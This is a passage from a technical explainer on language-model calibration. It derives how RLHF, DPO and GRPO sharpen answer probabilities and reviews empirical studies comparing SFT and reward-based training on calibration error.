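Calibration also depends on the loss on new data, not on the training data. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found overconfident in 2017 had been trained with log loss too. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the small datasets of the time. The networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so they were more confident on new images than their accuracy there justified. A language model trains on so much text that its training loss and its loss on new text are nearly the same. Developers of language models also usually stop training before the loss on new text starts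 to rise, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* notes, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy doesn't fall.

The theory strictly covers only questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text. The Apple researchers argue that pretraining data is so broad that a model behaves as if it had trained on the test questions, at least when the questions and prompts are not unusual. They name TruthfulQA as a likely exception because its questions involve popular misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the answer options were lettered, so whether a dataset is an exception may depend on the prompt.

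In another experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, training with log loss produced calibration on the kinds of questions in the training data, but that calibration did not reliably carry over to other kinds. The researchers trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether the models would answer it correctly. After training on trivia questions, the largest models were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. They were very poorly calibrated on a test of predicting the missing last word of a passage, because they gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Adding that task and two others to the training data solved the problem.

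### Why calibration can fail on a single subject

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of law and biology questions, always with 70% confidence, and gets 60% of the law questions and 80% of the biology questions right. It is perfectly calibrated overall, because 70% of its answers are right. A correction based on confidence alone would give every answer the same new confidence, and 70% is already the best single value, so only a correction that treats law and biology differently could lower the loss.

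*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also covers calibration on several kinds of questions at once. A model achieves this if no correction that depends on the kind of question would improve its predictions. The researchers expect this where a model can easily tell the kinds apart, as with their four datasets. Most language models can surely tell law from biology, but they would also have to learn how far off their confidence is in each subject, using the small part of the training text that deals with it. The theory therefore makes a much stronger prediction for the average over many subjects than for any one of them.

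GPT-3's results on MMLU fit this pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues found that without examples in the prompt, its average confidence in a subject was only weakly related to its accuracy there. Its calibration error in elementary mathematics was 19.4%, measured with a root-mean-square version of ECE. A few solved examples in the prompt narrowed the largest gap between confidence and accuracy without further training, so the poor calibration can't have come only from the model lacking knowledge of its accuracy in each subject.

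## How optimizing for reward concentrates probability on one answer

Reinforcement learning replaces the log loss with a score for whatever the model outputs, and a model scores highest by always giving its best answer. Paul Christiano made this argument in March 2023, in the LessWrong discussion of GPT-4's launch. He wrote that if a model gives A an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance, he would want it to say A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than say B one time in five.

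RLHF changes a base model's probabilities from describing what text is likely to come next to describing what the model should output to get a good rating. Christiano therefore expected an RLHF model to put all its probability on the best response, which would appear as bad calibration on a plot like OpenAI's.

The arithmetic is simple. During reinforcement learning the model samples its replies, so a model with a probability of $p$ on A says A that often. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then

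$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

The reward rises linearly with $p$ until $p$ reaches 1. It is 0.68 at $p = 0.8$ and 0.80 at $p = 1$. Log loss would instead keep $p$ at 0.8.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, described the same change of objective in a May 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He said a base model has to put a probability on everything, and so "ends up being very calibrated", while post-training optimizes for outputs that people will like and find useful. Schulman did not go on to say that this change reduces calibration, but his account of the two objectives fits Christiano's.

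### Could a better reward preserve calibration?

One commenter replied that RLHF would probably be better if it acted as a proper scoring rule on factual questions, at least yes-or-no ones. The model's probability of saying yes would then equal its probability that yes is correct. He argued that an ideal reward for such questions should depend only on whether the answer is true.

That last condition is not enough, because the reward in the calculation above depends only on truth and still pushes $p$ to 1. If a reward depends only on the chosen letter, the expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so it cannot make 0.8 better than every other value. A proper reward would have to depend on the probability itself. For example, it could be the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct letter, which is the same as applying the log loss to an answer key.

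A reward can also be proper for stated confidence if the model includes that confidence in its output. Suppose the model writes "A, 80%" and the reward is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If A is right 80% of the time, the expected reward is 0.84 for stating 80% and 0.80 for stating 100%. The model does best by always writing "A, 80%". Its stated confidence is then perfectly calibrated, even though it generates the letter A with probability 1.

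*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) applied a version of this to Llama 2 7B, using proper scoring rules to score the predictions that readers make from the model's text. The resulting model was much better calibrated than versions fine-tuned for factuality, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biography writing, neither of which was in the training data. Reinforcement learning is therefore compatible with calibrated wording, though the method was not meant to preserve answer probabilities.

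Christiano agreed that RLHF probably isn't a proper scoring rule even when the model has to state its uncertainty, because a learned reward makes poor quantitative trade-offs. He thought this had nothing to do with the GPT-4 plot, where the model can only pick a letter.

Schulman described a similar problem with learned rewards in a talk at UC Berkeley on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he said that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no effective signal of how much better. He was explaining why ChatGPT makes things up, not the calibration plots.

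The size of the difference in reward matters when a model decides whether to hedge. Suppose hedging adds $G$ to the reward when the answer is wrong and subtracts $L$ when it is right. Hedging then increases the expected reward if the chance of being right is below $G/(G+L)$. The model should hedge below 50% if $G = L$, and below 80% if $G = 4L$. The outcomes rank in the same order in both cases, so the ranking alone cannot determine the cut-off.

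### The effect of a KL penalty

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward model has seen only a small part of possible text and may score strange outputs far too high, so the penalty keeps the language model near familiar text. Developers measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

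Let $b_i$ be the base model's probability for option $i$, $p_i$ the new probability and $r_i$ the expected reward. Training then maximises

$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{b_i}$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best distribution is

$$p_i^* = \frac{1}{Z}\, b_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_j b_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}$$

To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r_i = \beta \log(p_i^*/b_i) + \beta \log Z$, and substitute that into $J$:

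$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p_i^*}$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$, so $J$ is highest when $p = p^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole sequences of actions and notes that the result was already known in research that treats control as a form of inference.

In the running example, the base model gives its top option 0.70 and the other three 0.10 each, and these match the options' chances of being right. If each option's expected reward $r_i$ equals its chance of being right, the formula adds $r_i/\beta$ to its logit, so the top option's lead over each of the others grows from 1.95 to $1.95 + 0.6/\beta$. With $\beta$ at about 0.23, the lead is about 4.56. The top option's probability becomes 0.97 and the others' become 0.01 each, the same as in the sharpened copy.

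| β | Top option | Each other option | Excess over 70% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward training | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.063 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.886 | 0.038 | 0.19 |
| 0.23 | 0.969 | 0.010 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.0004 | 0.30 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. The model picks the same letter throughout, and only its confidence changes.

Only the size of the rewards relative to $\beta$ matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of 0.23 has no special meaning outside this example.

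The KL penalty does little to prevent this kind of sharpening. It is large when the model produces outputs to which the base model gives almost no probability, but small when the model drops outputs that were fairly likely under the base model. Putting all the probability on an option that started at 0.70 gives a KL divergence of only $\log(1/0.70)$, or 0.36. With $\beta = 0.23$, the penalty is 0.08, while the expected reward rises from 0.52 to 0.70.

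### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) reinterprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood of the evidence that the output is good, and the trained model approximates the posterior. Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), argues that this explains where the KL penalty comes from, since without a prior there would be nothing to update. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a weak penalty amounts to treating the evidence as absolute truth, while a strong one produces only a modest update.

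Bayesian updating preserves calibration if the likelihood carries new information about which answer is correct. In the running example, though, the reward for A is the 70% chance that A is right. The base model's probability already reflected that chance, so multiplying the two counts the same information twice.

This double counting can easily arise with a reward model trained on human preferences. Such models usually treat the difference between two responses' rewards as the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. Suppose labellers compare pairs of answer letters of which exactly one is right, and always prefer the right one. On questions like the one in the running example, labellers will prefer A to B seven times as often as B to A. If the reward model can't tell these questions apart any better than the base model can, it will learn a reward difference of $\log 7$ between A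 and B. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the base model's ratio of 7 to 1 by another 7, which makes it 49 to 1 and raises A's probability from 0.70 to 0.94.

If a reward model contained information the language model lacked, training on its rewards could raise accuracy as well as confidence. But developers often build the reward model from the SFT version of the same language model, so most of the information missing from one is probably missing from the other.

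### Why the fit might differ between bins

The LessWrong commenter who noticed the better fit in the lower bins objected that Christiano's argument did not explain it, because if reward training put all the probability on one answer, every prediction would be at 0 or 1 and the bins in between would be empty. This is true of complete sharpening, but partial sharpening does produce an uneven fit, as the few invented questions in the table show. Their base probabilities are also the true chances of being right, and $\beta$ is again 0.23.

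| Base probabilities | Probabilities after reward training | Excess for the top option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.24, 0.24, 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.28, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.91, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.31 |

After training, options with probabilities between 10% and 40% are off by at most 0.11, and those above 50% by at least 0.17. An option that ends up in the lower range has usually moved little, either because the question was close or because the option was the runner-up. Some options in this range are overrated, like the top option of the first question (by 0.06), and others are underrated, like the runner-up of the third (by 0.11). When both kinds fall in the same bin, their errors partly cancel. Errors above 50% don't cancel, because those options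 are all chosen answers, and reward training pushes their probabilities up.

Other questions would give different numbers, and OpenAI's plot is too coarse to test the pattern closely. But the uneven fit is consistent with incomplete sharpening.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula describes the end point of training, which real runs may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often add little over stopping the run once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. In a run that stops early, sharpening depends as much on the length of training as on $\beta$. OpenAI did not disclose a penalty, a value of $\beta$ or a stopping rule for GPT-4.

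The prior is usually an SFT model rather than the base model, so it already includes any miscalibration from SFT. OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning of InstructGPT, an earlier assistant. If OpenAI did the same for GPT-4, the log loss on that text would have worked against the sharpening.

Another assumption is that the reward tracks correctness. Human raters often can't check an answer, and Schulman said in his Berkeley talk that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". A common misconception may sound more convincing than the truth. Reward training could then make the model more confident in the wrong letter and change the ranking of the options, which stays the same in the examples above.

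The largest gap in the argument is that RLHF rewards whole replies to users' requests, and most of those requests are not multiple-choice questions. When a reply does begin with a letter, the formula multiplies that letter's probability by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the base model might continue. When training contains no such replies, the reward doesn't directly change the letters' probabilities, and any sharpening has to come from a more general habit. A model that has learned to commit to its best answer in prose may do the same with A, B, C and D. But a model could also learn to express doubt in words, such as "probably A", without any effect on its letter probabilities. Christiano's argument makes overconfidence in the letters likely, but the ECE of 0.074 can't be derived from it.

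### Reward models that prefer high stated confidence

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought instead that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 how sure it was, and that the RLHF model exaggerated its confidence because doing so earned a higher reward. Christiano replied that "calibration" in such a report nearly always refers to the model's own probabilities rather than the confidence it states. He also said that he would find such exaggeration surprising and that OpenAI's researchers would probably see it as a significant problem.

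The suggestion was wrong about the plot, but later work found that some reward models favour high stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025) using RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and attached a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each response. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3.

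In one comparison, the two responses differed only in their scores. In another, the worse response had the high score and the better response the low one. The percentages below come from the preference counts that Leng and colleagues reported. ArmoRM and Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture are reward models for PPO. Tulu-2-DPO-7B is a DPO model, which can serve as a reward model because DPO implicitly learns a reward.

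| Test | ArmoRM | Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scores: prefers the better response | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Better response twice: prefers the high score | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Worse response twice: prefers the high score | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Scores reversed: prefers the worse response | 59% | 52% | 36% |

Attaching a high score to the worse response made the two PPO reward models prefer it more than half the time. Without scores, ArmoRM preferred the worse response in only 8% of pairs. The bias was much weaker in the DPO model, so the strength of the bias depends on the reward model.

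The test was somewhat artificial because preference data rarely contains confidence scores. The reward models were rating a kind of text that was rare in their training data, and they may simply have given higher rewards to larger numbers. Leng and colleagues also varied only the scores, not the tone of the responses, so their experiment doesn't show whether reward models give higher rewards to "definitely" than to "I think", though that is plausible.

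### Two changes to PPO

Leng and colleagues then tried to remove the bias in two ways. One of them, PPO-M, attaches both high and low scores to each response and retrains the reward model to prefer the high score on better responses and the low score on worse ones. After this retraining, Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture preferred the high score on worse responses only 38% of the time, down from 94%, and it ranked responses without scores about as well as before.

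PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses it. The procedure removes the confidence score from the reply, computes the reward $\hat{r}$ for what is left and compares it with a running average $\bar{r}$ of past rewards. The final reward is

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reply is 1 point better than average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and a stated confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. For a reply 1 point worse than average, the signs are reversed.

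They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with each method and tested them on six datasets, including exam questions from MMLU and grade-school mathematics. The models answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning, which makes 24 combinations of model, dataset and answer format. An extra control used ordinary PPO with the biased reward model, but some of its training prompts asked for a confidence score. The figures in the table are for stated confidence and are simple averages over the 24 combinations.

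| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 0.378 | 0.560 | 56.7% |
| PPO | 0.362 | 0.555 | 59.4% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.388 | 0.533 | 59.2% |
| PPO-M | 0.307 | 0.562 | 59.9% |
| PPO-C | 0.298 | 0.563 | 59.7% |

PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 combinations, and PPO-C did in all 24. Neither method reduced accuracy on average, and scores on a test of conversational ability stayed about the same.

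The AUROC, however, stayed near 0.56, only a little better than chance, so the modified methods lowered the models' overall confidence without making them much better at recognising their own errors. The rewards help explain why. The PPO-C formula is linear in $s$, so it is not a proper scoring rule. When the expected reward is above average, the best confidence to state is 10 out of 10, and otherwise it is 0. PPO-M trains the reward model on whether confidence should be higher or lower, but not by how much. Both methods worked mainly because the original models were so overconfident that almost any downward pressure would have helped.

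A version for DPO did better on this point, reducing the average ECE of a Mistral model from 0.362 to 0.224 and raising its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63. A control model trained on the same data without the confidence scores showed about half of the reduction in ECE.

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than SFT alone, but PPO's ECE was lower in 13 of the 24 combinations, probably because PPO also made the models more accurate. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step on the mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. For a model that is overconfident at every level, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. By that calculation, average stated confidence rose in all 24 combinations, though only from roughly 94.5% to 95.6% on average.

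The control with confidence prompts is better evidence that biased rewards matter, because the reward model rated the stated confidence scores directly. Llama 3 8B's average stated confidence rose to about 99%, and on some datasets the model stated full confidence on nearly every question. The same control had little effect on Mistral 7B, which was trained with a different reward model.

### Which explanation applies to the GPT-4 plots

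A general preference for confident replies would not directly change the answer probabilities in the GPT-4 plots. If a reward model adds the same bonus $c$ to any confident reply, whichever letter it contains, confident wording becomes more common. But the formula multiplies the probability of every letter by the same factor, $e^{c/\beta}$, which cancels when the four probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

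Those odds change only if the reward differs between the letters, as it does when right answers earn more than wrong ones. Leng and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suggest that sharpened output probabilities may explain the overconfidence OpenAI reported, and they present bias in reward models as a cause of the overconfidence that models express in words.

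## Which stage of post-training does the damage

OpenAI's two plots don't show how much SFT and PPO each affected GPT-4's calibration. Other researchers have since measured calibration between the stages, using open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Their results differ most for SFT, which did most of the harm in one early study but cut the calibration error by almost 80% in a recent one.

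### The first experiments, in 2023

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked the calibration of LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, through instruction tuning (SFT on instruction-response pairs) and then PPO. For instruction tuning, they used either Alpaca, which has 52,000 pairs generated by an OpenAI model, or 11,000 pairs from OpenAssistant written by volunteers. They used equal numbers of pairs when comparing the two. They measured top-answer ECE on MMLU and on two next-token prediction tests, one with ordinary text and one with the names of entities in Wikipedia articles.

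Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. Full training on Alpaca did the most harm, and training on OpenAssistant did less. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA, but further passes quickly reversed the gain. Calibration held up much better with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

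This pattern looks like overfitting, probably the same problem that made Guo and colleagues' image classifiers overconfident. On a third pass through a small dataset, a model can lower its loss by becoming more certain of responses it has partly memorised. Zhu and colleagues suspected that Alpaca did more harm because it was less varied, having been generated from only 175 seed tasks, but admitted this was mostly intuition.

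PPO then left the ECE roughly unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that RLHF helps to maintain calibration. The experiment supports that only weakly. They trained with LoRA, which had also limited the harm from SFT, and used a learning rate about one twentieth of their rate for SFT with LoRA. They didn't report whether the reward rose, so PPO may have barely changed the model. The feedback also came from GPT-4's rankings of the responses, not from people.

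In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) started from the same base model and found almost the reverse. Like OpenAI, they plotted all four MMLU options. They rescaled each question's four probabilities to sum to 1, sorted them into ten bins and computed the mean squared distance between the plot and the diagonal, the square root of which gives a typical distance.

| Training after LLaMA-7B | Mean squared error | Typical distance |
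| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0212 | 0.146 |
| RLHF | 0.0162 | 0.127 |
| SuperHF | 0.0158 | 0.126 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.0081 | 0.090 |
| Instruction tuning, then RLHF | 0.0102 | 0.101 |
| Instruction tuning, then SuperHF | 0.0050 | 0.071 |

Here instruction tuning, on about 12,000 examples, greatly improved calibration, and RLHF then made it slightly worse, increasing the typical distance by about one percentage point. Mukobi and colleagues apparently gave every bin equal weight, so a few predictions in a sparse bin could cause a change that small. Both RLHF models were still better calibrated than the base model, so the experiment does not reproduce the drop OpenAI reported. We can also conclude little from the improvement when RLHF was applied directly to LLaMA, because that run did not significantly raise the reward.

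Mukobi and colleagues developed SuperHF as an alternative to PPO. The language model generates a batch of responses, a reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on it with log loss. This method also optimizes for reward, yet calibration improved. They speculated that log loss was responsible, but training with log loss on responses selected for high reward doesn't fit the model to the truth.

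The KL penalty may be a better explanation, because SuperHF reverses its direction. Ordinary RLHF averages the log ratio of probabilities over the new model's outputs, while SuperHF averages it over the starting model's. In the running example, the ordinary divergence is only 0.36 after complete sharpening. The reversed divergence grows without limit as the model sharpens, because the starting model still gives 0.30 to the options that the new model drops. SuperHF therefore penalises extreme sharpening much more heavily. Mukobi and colleagues did not test whether this was the cause.

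### Separating DPO from SFT

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper from Apple, compares a cleaner sequence of models: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version after SFT, and another after SFT and DPO. As in the paper's other tests, confidence was the fraction of 50 sampled answers that shared the most common meaning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This fits the paper's theory, which covers only training with a proper loss.

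The comparison covers only one family of models, and it measures free-text answers instead of answer letters. Still, it is the only experiment described here that starts with a well-calibrated base model and isolates the effect of training on preferences. The SFT version learned from dialogues generated by ChatGPT, so imitating another model does not necessarily harm calibration as much as the DPO that followed.

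DPO can sharpen probabilities drastically. Its loss for a pair of responses is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi_0(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)/\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the new model's probability, $\pi_0$ the starting model's and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The loss depends only on how far the odds between the two responses have moved. Suppose the preference data favour A over B seven times out of eight on questions the model can't tell apart. The average loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the change in log-odds equals $\log 7$, or 1.95. At $\beta = 1$ the odds grow sevenfold, as in the earlier reward-model example. At $\beta = 0.05$, the log-odds would have to change by 39, which leaves B with practically no probability.

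### Experiments that begin after reinforcement learning

That value of 0.05 comes from *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), in which researchers at Amazon trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the same material. They used SFT on one copy, DPO on another and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on the third. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The reward here was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which makes this use of GRPO a form of RLVR.

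Their data covered seven tasks, with 5,000 training examples for each. For four of the tasks, including reading comprehension and commonsense questions, they measured confidence as the rescaled probability of the answer. For the other three, grade-school mathematics and two versions of a trivia test, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The figures below are averages over the seven tasks.

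| Training | Accuracy | Top-answer ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly did better than GRPO and DPO. ECE fell with both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered the AUROC, although according to the paper's abstract both methods "degraded confidence reliability". Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, and their detailed results support this. On the four tasks with answer probabilities, average confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.4% with either method, while accuracy rose by several points.

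The experiment could show only a little damage because Alibaba had already trained the model with GRPO. The model's average confidence started at 98.5%, so it could rise by at most 1.5 points. Sharpening is easier to see in answers where confidence still had room to rise. Xie and colleagues sorted each task's answers into ten equal groups by confidence, and the next table shows the least confident group, averaged over the four tasks.

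| Training | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 85% | 48% | 37 |
| SFT | 56% | 55% | 1 |
| GRPO | 94% | 55% | 39 |
| DPO | 94% | 54% | 40 |

GRPO and DPO made the model much more confident in the answers it was least sure of. Accuracy on those answers also rose, but by less, so the gap between confidence and accuracy there widened slightly even as the overall ECE fell.

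The trivia questions show the reward's effect more directly. GRPO rewarded the model for correctly judging its own answers with "Yes" or "No". The model maximizes its expected reward by always replying "No" when an answer has a 44% chance of being right, and "Yes" when the chance is 67%. Confidence should therefore jump from 0 to 1 at an accuracy of 50%. The fifth and sixth confidence groups fall on either side of that point.

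| Training | Fifth group: accuracy | Fifth group: confidence | Sixth group: accuracy | Sixth group: confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 45% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| SFT | 44% | 46% | 64% | 64% |
| GRPO | 44% | 1% | 67% | 96% |
| DPO | 42% | 29% | 62% | 100% |

GRPO corrected the model's bias towards "Yes" but kept its confidence extreme, as Christiano's argument predicts for a reward that depends only on being right. SFT produced intermediate values close to the actual accuracy. GRPO included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, so it could do very little to prevent sharpening.

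In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared SFT with GRPO, using 500 training examples for each of two tasks: answering commonsense questions and deciding whether a prompt is safe. They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and on a related dataset it was not trained on. The table gives simple averages over the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

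| Training | Accuracy | Top-answer ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| SFT | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |

SFT had the lowest ECE in all twelve combinations. On the related datasets alone, it lowered the average ECE from 0.156 to 0.068, so the benefit extended beyond the training dataset. GRPO also lowered ECE from the starting model every time, mostly by making the models more accurate. For example, when the 4-billion-parameter model was trained to classify prompts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, its accuracy rose by 15 points and its ECE fell by 13.

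Yaldiz and colleagues write that RLVR produces extremely overconfident models, but most of the models' answers already had confidence near 1 before RLVR, so it left them overconfident rather than making them so. The paper calls the starting models "base", but they were probably the released, post-trained versions, because Alibaba puts "Base" in the names of its pretrained Qwen3 models. If so, neither this experiment nor the one at Amazon measured what reinforcement learning does to a pretrained model.

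### What reasoning does to the measurement

The GRPO models in this comparison reasoned before answering, while the SFT models answered immediately. Yaldiz and colleagues used the probability of the final answer token as the measure of confidence for both. Some of the difference between SFT and GRPO may therefore come from the reasoning.

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to B in 70% of samples and to C in the other 30%, and B is right 70% of the time. In each sample, the model then gives the letter it reached a probability of 0.99, because it is only copying the conclusion of its reasoning. Measured by that last token, the model is extremely overconfident. But the share of samples that reach B is a perfectly calibrated estimate of the chance that B is right. Sampling many answers, as the Apple researchers did, would detect the uncertainty that is missing from the last token's probability.

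Yaldiz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after drawing 64 responses per question from the starting models. In their account, the final token only reflects the decision reached in the reasoning and carries no information about confidence. Reinforcement learning can only make existing kinds of responses more common, so by this measure, even a perfectly designed reward for choosing between sampled responses would have few or no well-calibrated ones to reinforce.

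GPT-4's plots avoid this problem because OpenAI used the probabilities of the answer letters directly. But many later models reason before they answer, and their confidence can change as they reason. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence before, during and after reasoning on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

The comparison used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all trained on the same problems. The SFT version imitated correct solutions written by a larger reasoning model. The GRPO version was rewarded for correct answers. The third version used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities at each step.

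Their confidence score measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. It isn't a probability of being right, so they couldn't compare it with accuracy on a calibration plot. Instead, they tested whether a high score before the model reasoned identified the problems it could solve. To test the score after reasoning, they compared a majority vote over many solutions with a vote among the 10% that had the highest average score.

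| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of vote among most confident 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

GRPO made the model's confidence before reasoning misleading, since scores tended to be higher on the problems it failed. Yet the same model had the most useful confidence after reasoning. Choosing its most confident solutions raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while doing the same with the SFT version lowered it by 5.4 points.

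No training method was best at every stage, but during reasoning the SFT version had the most dependable confidence signal. Abandoning its least confident solutions early raised its accuracy on one set of competition problems from 19% to 27% and used only 30% of the tokens.

Two of the four problem sets have only 30 problems each, but the largest, with 500, shows the same ordering before reasoning and the same reversal afterwards. The score before reasoning is harder to interpret because it comes from the first token of the solution, so it may partly reflect whether the model has a habitual opening phrase. A model that begins every solution with the same words will have a high score even on a problem it can't solve.

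### Why the results for SFT differ

The studies used very different examples for SFT, and the results depend a lot on whether those examples contained correct answers to the kind of question in the test.

| Study | What the model imitated | Result of SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | General instruction data, up to three passes | Usually higher ECE, sometimes lower on MMLU after one pass |
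| Mukobi and colleagues | General instruction data | Much closer to the diagonal on MMLU |
| *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* | ChatGPT's dialogues | Better calibrated than after DPO |
| Xie and colleagues | Correct labels, plus the model's own correct solutions | Much lower ECE on the same tasks |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Correct labels | Much lower ECE on the same and related tasks |
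| Li and colleagues | A larger model's correct solutions | Poorer ranking of problems before reasoning |

When SFT trains a model on correct labels for the tested task, it applies log loss directly to those labels and so favours calibration on that task, as in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment with trivia questions.

General instruction data contain no such pressure. If the responses come from another model (the teacher), log loss favours matching the teacher's choices, whether or not they are right. If the teacher always writes its most likely answer and is right 70% of the time, a student that can predict these answers perfectly has the lowest loss when it gives them a probability of 1. The student is then perfectly calibrated as a predictor of the teacher but 30 points overconfident about the truth. This example shows how a proper loss could pass on one model's sharpened answers to another,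 though none of these experiments tested that directly.

The number of passes through the data also affects calibration. Zhu and colleagues found that even human-written examples harmed it when repeated often enough. Xie and colleagues trained for 1,600 steps with 32 examples per step, or about one and a half passes through their 35,000 examples. A model is more likely to be well calibrated after SFT if training stops before it memorises the data.

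Whether training helps or hurts calibration can also depend on how well calibrated the model was at the start. Zhu and colleagues began with a base model calibrated well enough for SFT to make it worse, while Xie and colleagues began with a badly overconfident model that had much room to improve.

The same change can also improve one measure and worsen another. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, half of them with complete confidence, and further training reduces the errors to 14% but makes the model completely confident in all its wrong answers. ECE may well fall because accuracy has improved. But completely confident errors have risen from 10% to 14% of all questions, which is worse for someone who checks only low-confidence answers.

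### What the experiments agree on

SFT with correct labels reliably makes an overconfident model better calibrated on similar questions, and it did so for every model and task that Xie, Yaldiz and their colleagues tested. This finding is more relevant to repairing calibration than to the SFT that turns a base model into an assistant, which mostly uses sample replies to users' requests. Ordinary instruction tuning can also damage calibration, but it doesn't always.

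Training on rewards or preferences did not repair calibration to a similar degree. DPO left the Mistral model significantly miscalibrated, and both DPO and GRPO left Qwen models that were already overconfident near 99% confidence on questions with fixed answer options. These methods can still lower ECE by making a model more accurate, and GRPO can make confidence after reasoning more useful. But there is little evidence that they teach a model to give moderate probabilities to answers it is unsure about.

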